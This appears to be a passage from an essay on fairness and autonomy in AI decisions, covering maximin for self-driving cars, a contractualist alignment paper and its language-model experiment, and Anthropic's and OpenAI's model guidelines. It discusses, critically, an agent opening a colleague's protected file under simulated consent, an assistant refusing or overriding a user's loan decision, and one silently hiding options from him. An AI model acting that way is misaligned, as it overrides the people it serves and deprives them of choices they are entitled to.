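The philosopher Derek Leben proposed in 2017 that a self-driving car should follow a rule derived from Rawls, called maximin. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action, then picks the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. If two actions tie, the car compares the next-worst-off people. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule if they didn't know which position they would occupy in the crash.

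Here is an invented case with three people and two possible actions:

| Action | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Swerve | 45% | 45% | 40% | 40% | 1.3 |

Under maximin, the car swerves because 40% is better than 30%. The pedestrian gains 10 percentage points, and the other two lose 45 each.

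Rational people behind a veil of ignorance probably would not agree to this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three has a 70% chance of surviving if the car stays in its lane and about 43% if it swerves. With money, a cautious person might accept a lower average for a higher minimum, but caution makes no difference here because the only outcomes are living and dying, and anyone who prefers living should want the higher chance of it. To defend maximin, Leben has to deny, as Rawls does, that the parties can assign equal odds to the positions, or argue that the pedestrian has a claim to protection that doesn't derive from self-interest.

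Maximin avoids the problem of bargaining power. Under the Nash solution, Ann got 70 of the 100 units because she could fall back on 40 if negotiations failed. Maximin ignores her fallback, and would split the units equally if each person's benefit depended only on their share. Like Rawls's argument, however, the rule cannot persuade anyone who doubts that people are equals. It also requires a common scale for comparing people's prospects, which is easy to find for chances of survival but much harder for most other things a robot might distribute.

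Leben's rule conflicts with the German ban in the case of the frail man. The worst-off person has a 60% chance of survival if the car hits him and a 90% chance if it hits the woman, so under maximin the car always hits the woman. Both approaches treat people as equals, but the German rule requires the car to ignore differences in vulnerability, while Leben's requires it to compensate for them. A familiar objection to compensating is that a car choosing between two cyclists would aim for the one wearing a helmet.

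### Simulating an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machines should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. In the ideal case, the parties have perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. No machine can work out the result of that negotiation for every decision, so it would choose among methods that take less computation, and use more computation when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

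The methods vary in how much of the negotiation takes place, and in how much it settles at once.

| What the parties settle | People negotiate | The machine simulates | The machine reuses a past result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Direct negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| The weight of each person's welfare | For example, a health body setting priorities | Inferring what weight a choice implies | Stored weights |
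| A rule for many cases | For example, a legislature | Universalisation | Stored rule |

In virtual bargaining, the machine models what each person wants and simulates a negotiation between them. People seemed to use universalisation when they judged the man with the fishing hook. Levine and colleagues count ordinary training on human feedback as a use of precedent, since the model learns from past judgements and applies them to similar cases.

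They suggest a formula for choosing a method. Let Δu be how much a person gains compared with no cooperation, and C the cost of using the method. For two people, the machine picks the method with the highest expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂) − C

Suppose a stored rule would give each of two people a gain of 3 at a cost of 1, and virtual bargaining would give each a gain of 4 at a cost of 10. Each method's score is the product of the two gains minus the cost. The rule scores 9 − 1 = 8 and bargaining scores 16 − 10 = 6, so the machine uses the rule. If one person's gains were ten times as large, the rule would score 90 − 1 = 89 and bargaining would score 160 − 10 = 150, so the machine would simulate the bargain.

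This formula lacks an advantage of the Nash solution, which stays the same when one party's utilities are rescaled. If a designer recorded one person's gains on a scale ten times larger, the machine would switch from the rule to the simulation even though nothing about the case had changed. The designer needs a way to compare one person's gains with another's before trading them off against computing costs.

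The experiment tested whether language models could use these methods when told to. In some of the stories that the researchers used to develop their prompts, a stranger offers Hank money to damage a neighbour's property. In an easy case, Hank would get less than $20 for breaking all the neighbour's windows. In a hard case, he would get more than $1 million for something like sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The researchers marked refusal as correct in every easy case. They marked acceptance as correct in every hard case, because the neighbour would presumably agree to the forks in return for a share of the money.

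The main test used 240 similar stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it cannot reach. Four models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, answered under four kinds of prompt. They got almost all the easy cases right under every prompt. When told to follow rules, they wrote little but often got the hard cases wrong. They got nearly everything right when told to simulate bargaining, but wrote the most. When they could choose between the two methods, they were highly accurate and wrote less than when they simulated bargaining every time.

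The near-perfect scores show that the models could follow the method, but they don't establish that its answers are morally right. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one that rational bargainers would reach, and the bargaining prompt told models to ignore prior assumptions about rights. A model could also have scored perfectly without simulating any bargainers, by allowing every rule violation with a large benefit and a small harm. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs and more realistic cases.

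Their design does not fully solve the problem of bargaining power. They argue that agreement prevents one party from imposing its view on the others, and they exclude bargains that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion. But Ann doesn't deceive or coerce Ben when she says she can manage without him. A machine that maximised the product of their gains would still give her 70 units and Ben 30.

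The stored weights can be set to avoid this problem. Levine and colleagues suggest that weighting everyone's welfare equally might be a reasonable default, though designers could choose other weights to suit a system's function. Suppose Ann and Ben each get a utility equal to the square root of their share. A machine that maximizes the equally weighted sum of their utilities will give them 50 units each, regardless of what Ann would have without an agreement. In the full framework, however, the parties negotiate how much each person's welfare counts, and someone in Ann's position could hold out for a larger weight. The equal default is fair because the designer has already assumed that people have equal standing, not because the parties bargained for it.

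The framework can accommodate other assumptions. For example, a designer could replace the product of gains with Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject, as a footnote in the paper suggests. Simulated consent would still raise a problem of authority, because the colleague whose file the agent opens has not agreed to anything. If the machine wrongly predicts that she would agree, it overrides her while treating her as having consented.

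### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A chatbot usually deals with one person's choices about her own life, so equal authority matters more often than the division of goods. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long account of the values it wants its Claude models to have, which it uses in training. Anthropic wants them to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". This is a presumption about how to treat people, so experiments on bad choices don't refute it, though they are evidence of how often it will turn out well.

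Under the rules, if a user decides on a legal but very dangerous activity or "a risky personal venture", the model may express concern but should respect the decision. The rules count condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions as a fault, along with needless refusals and unrequested moralising. They also prohibit persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and deception through misleading framing or selective emphasis. An assistant therefore may not exploit a user's aversion to losses to frighten them out of a bad decision, even for their own good.

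Askell and colleagues also ask the model to care about a user's long-term flourishing. They try to avoid paternalism by appealing to the user's own judgement, for example by accepting reliance on the model if the user would endorse it on reflection. That test resembles Thaler and Sunstein's appeal to what people would choose under better conditions, and it is open to the same objection, that a person may have no settled view for reflection to uncover.

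The document lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values the model should weigh, along with autonomy, individual wellbeing and the protection of vulnerable groups. The list is in no particular order, and unequal treatment is not among the document's absolute prohibitions. The document calls for more care in consumer products, where vulnerable people are more likely to be present, than when a developer connects to the model directly without further instructions. This precaution depends on the setting, so the model can follow it without assessing any individual's mind.

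Askell and colleagues prefer good judgement to strict rules in most cases because rules can't anticipate every situation, but they concede that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. For example, a German regulator can check whether a car's software uses age, but it is much harder to check whether a model has given someone's autonomy the right weight.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the *Model Spec*. The April 2025 version made as many instructions as possible easy for users to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". The October 2025 version aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five underlying values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

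Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Supporting agency in this sense goes beyond leaving people alone, since someone who misunderstands a choice may need help before she can make it for herself. OpenAI also makes special provision for some users by age. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

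It is unclear how much the reorganisation will change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have answers that several principles would support, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the update, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

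### Two borrowers and one loan

Suppose Maya and Tom each ask an assistant about the same loan, which would let them start a delivery business. They would repay it in 12 monthly instalments, and the lender would take their van after a single missed payment. Each has a 5% chance of missing a payment in any given month, independently of the other months. The chance of losing the van during the year is then

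1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The assistant tells Maya and Tom about the 5% monthly risk. Maya works out the risk for the whole year and still wants the loan, because the business could pay well. Tom mistakes the monthly risk for the yearly one and replies that he can live with a one-in-twenty chance of losing his van.

The assistant could respond in three ways:

- Identical answers: it helps both of them apply and says nothing more about the risk.
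- Help fitted to the error: it tells Tom that the risk over the year is about 46%, checks whether he still wants the loan, and helps him apply if he does.
- Overriding the choice: it helps Maya apply but refuses to help Tom.

The German ban on distinctions based on mental constitution concerns whom a car may harm. A sensible version for advice would forbid the assistant to give Tom's interests less weight or take the decision away from him because he reasons badly. It would let the assistant explain the odds to him again, although identical answers look fair and a rule modelled on the ban might seem to require them. The assistant could also avoid much of the problem by giving everyone a better answer at the start, such as "about 46 in 100 borrowers like you would lose the van".

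Leben's maximin rule gives a less comfortable result, because it can favour overriding Tom. Suppose Maya's prospects score 60 whatever happens to Tom. Tom's score 40 if he borrows under a misunderstanding, 55 if he decides with the correct figure, and 56 if the assistant refuses to help. Deciding with the correct figure scores slightly lower than refusal because he sometimes takes the loan even after hearing the odds. Maximin then favours refusal. If losing control of the decision lowers Tom's score by 10 points, refusal scores only 46 and the rule favours fitted help. The rule therefore protects his authority only if the designer counts authority as part of well-being, which a score based on survival or money does not do.

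An assistant using Resource-Rational Contractualism risks negotiating with an imaginary Tom who has perfect information. If that Tom would turn down the loan, the assistant might conclude that the real Tom has in effect refused it. But the real Tom is in the conversation, and asking him takes almost no effort and is more reliable than simulating him, so by the framework's own standard the assistant should ask. A simulation is more useful for deciding on the general policy. Maya and Tom would both probably agree that an assistant should correct a customer who misstates a serious risk, because either of them could make such a mistake.

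Anthropic's document comes closest to covering Tom's case because it discusses risky personal ventures, and a delivery business is one. Askell and colleagues want the model to volunteer information the user would want and then respect the user's decision, which supports telling Tom about the 46% and letting him decide. OpenAI's aim of helping people understand, choose and act for themselves supports the same response. Both documents favor tailored help for an ordinary adult, though neither specifies exactly when concern for a vulnerable user should prevail.

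### When fitted help becomes ranking

Fitted help treats Maya and Tom differently, but it leaves both of them in charge. Carter's idea of opacity respect helps explain why this is acceptable. It holds that we should respond to what people outwardly do as agents, without looking into the abilities behind it. The assistant corrects a sentence Tom wrote, and it would correct the same sentence if Maya had written it, without needing to judge which of them is cleverer.

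The case is different if the assistant judges Tom's ability instead of his statement. Suppose it guesses from people's spelling and vocabulary who will misunderstand the odds, and it is right about 80% of those who will and 80% of those who won't. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers would misunderstand, it picks out 80 of them, along with 180 people who would understand. Over two-thirds of the people it picks out would get an explanation they didn't need and might reasonably find insulting.

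Memory makes this harder to avoid. According to Newsroom America, the updated Model Spec has a subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. A model that remembered Tom likes to see risks as whole numbers out of 100 would help him. If it instead recorded that he is bad with odds and left risky loans out of his search results from then on, he would have fewer choices than Maya without knowing it. Askell and colleagues would rule out hiding this from him, because they want a model to be open when it declines to help with something.

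An assistant can also err by taking too little account of ability. If it reads Tom's remark about one in twenty and says nothing, it treats an arithmetic mistake as a considered decision, and he may lose his van over a risk he never agreed to. Opacity respect does not justify silence here, since the mistake is obvious from his remark. A company might still prefer silence because identical answers are cheap to produce and easy to defend, especially if it earns a commission on each loan.

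The case is hardest if Tom hears the explanation several times and still insists that the risk is one in twenty. He may be stubborn, or he may have an illness that prevents him from understanding. Somebody has to assess his abilities to find out whether opacity respect applies to him at all, and a chatbot that sees only his messages cannot do that well. It could suggest that he wait a few days or talk to someone he trusts, and it could decline to submit the application and tell him so. If a qualified person then found that Tom could not understand this loan, that would be a reason to protect him from it, but not to take over his other decisions or give his losses less weight than Maya's.
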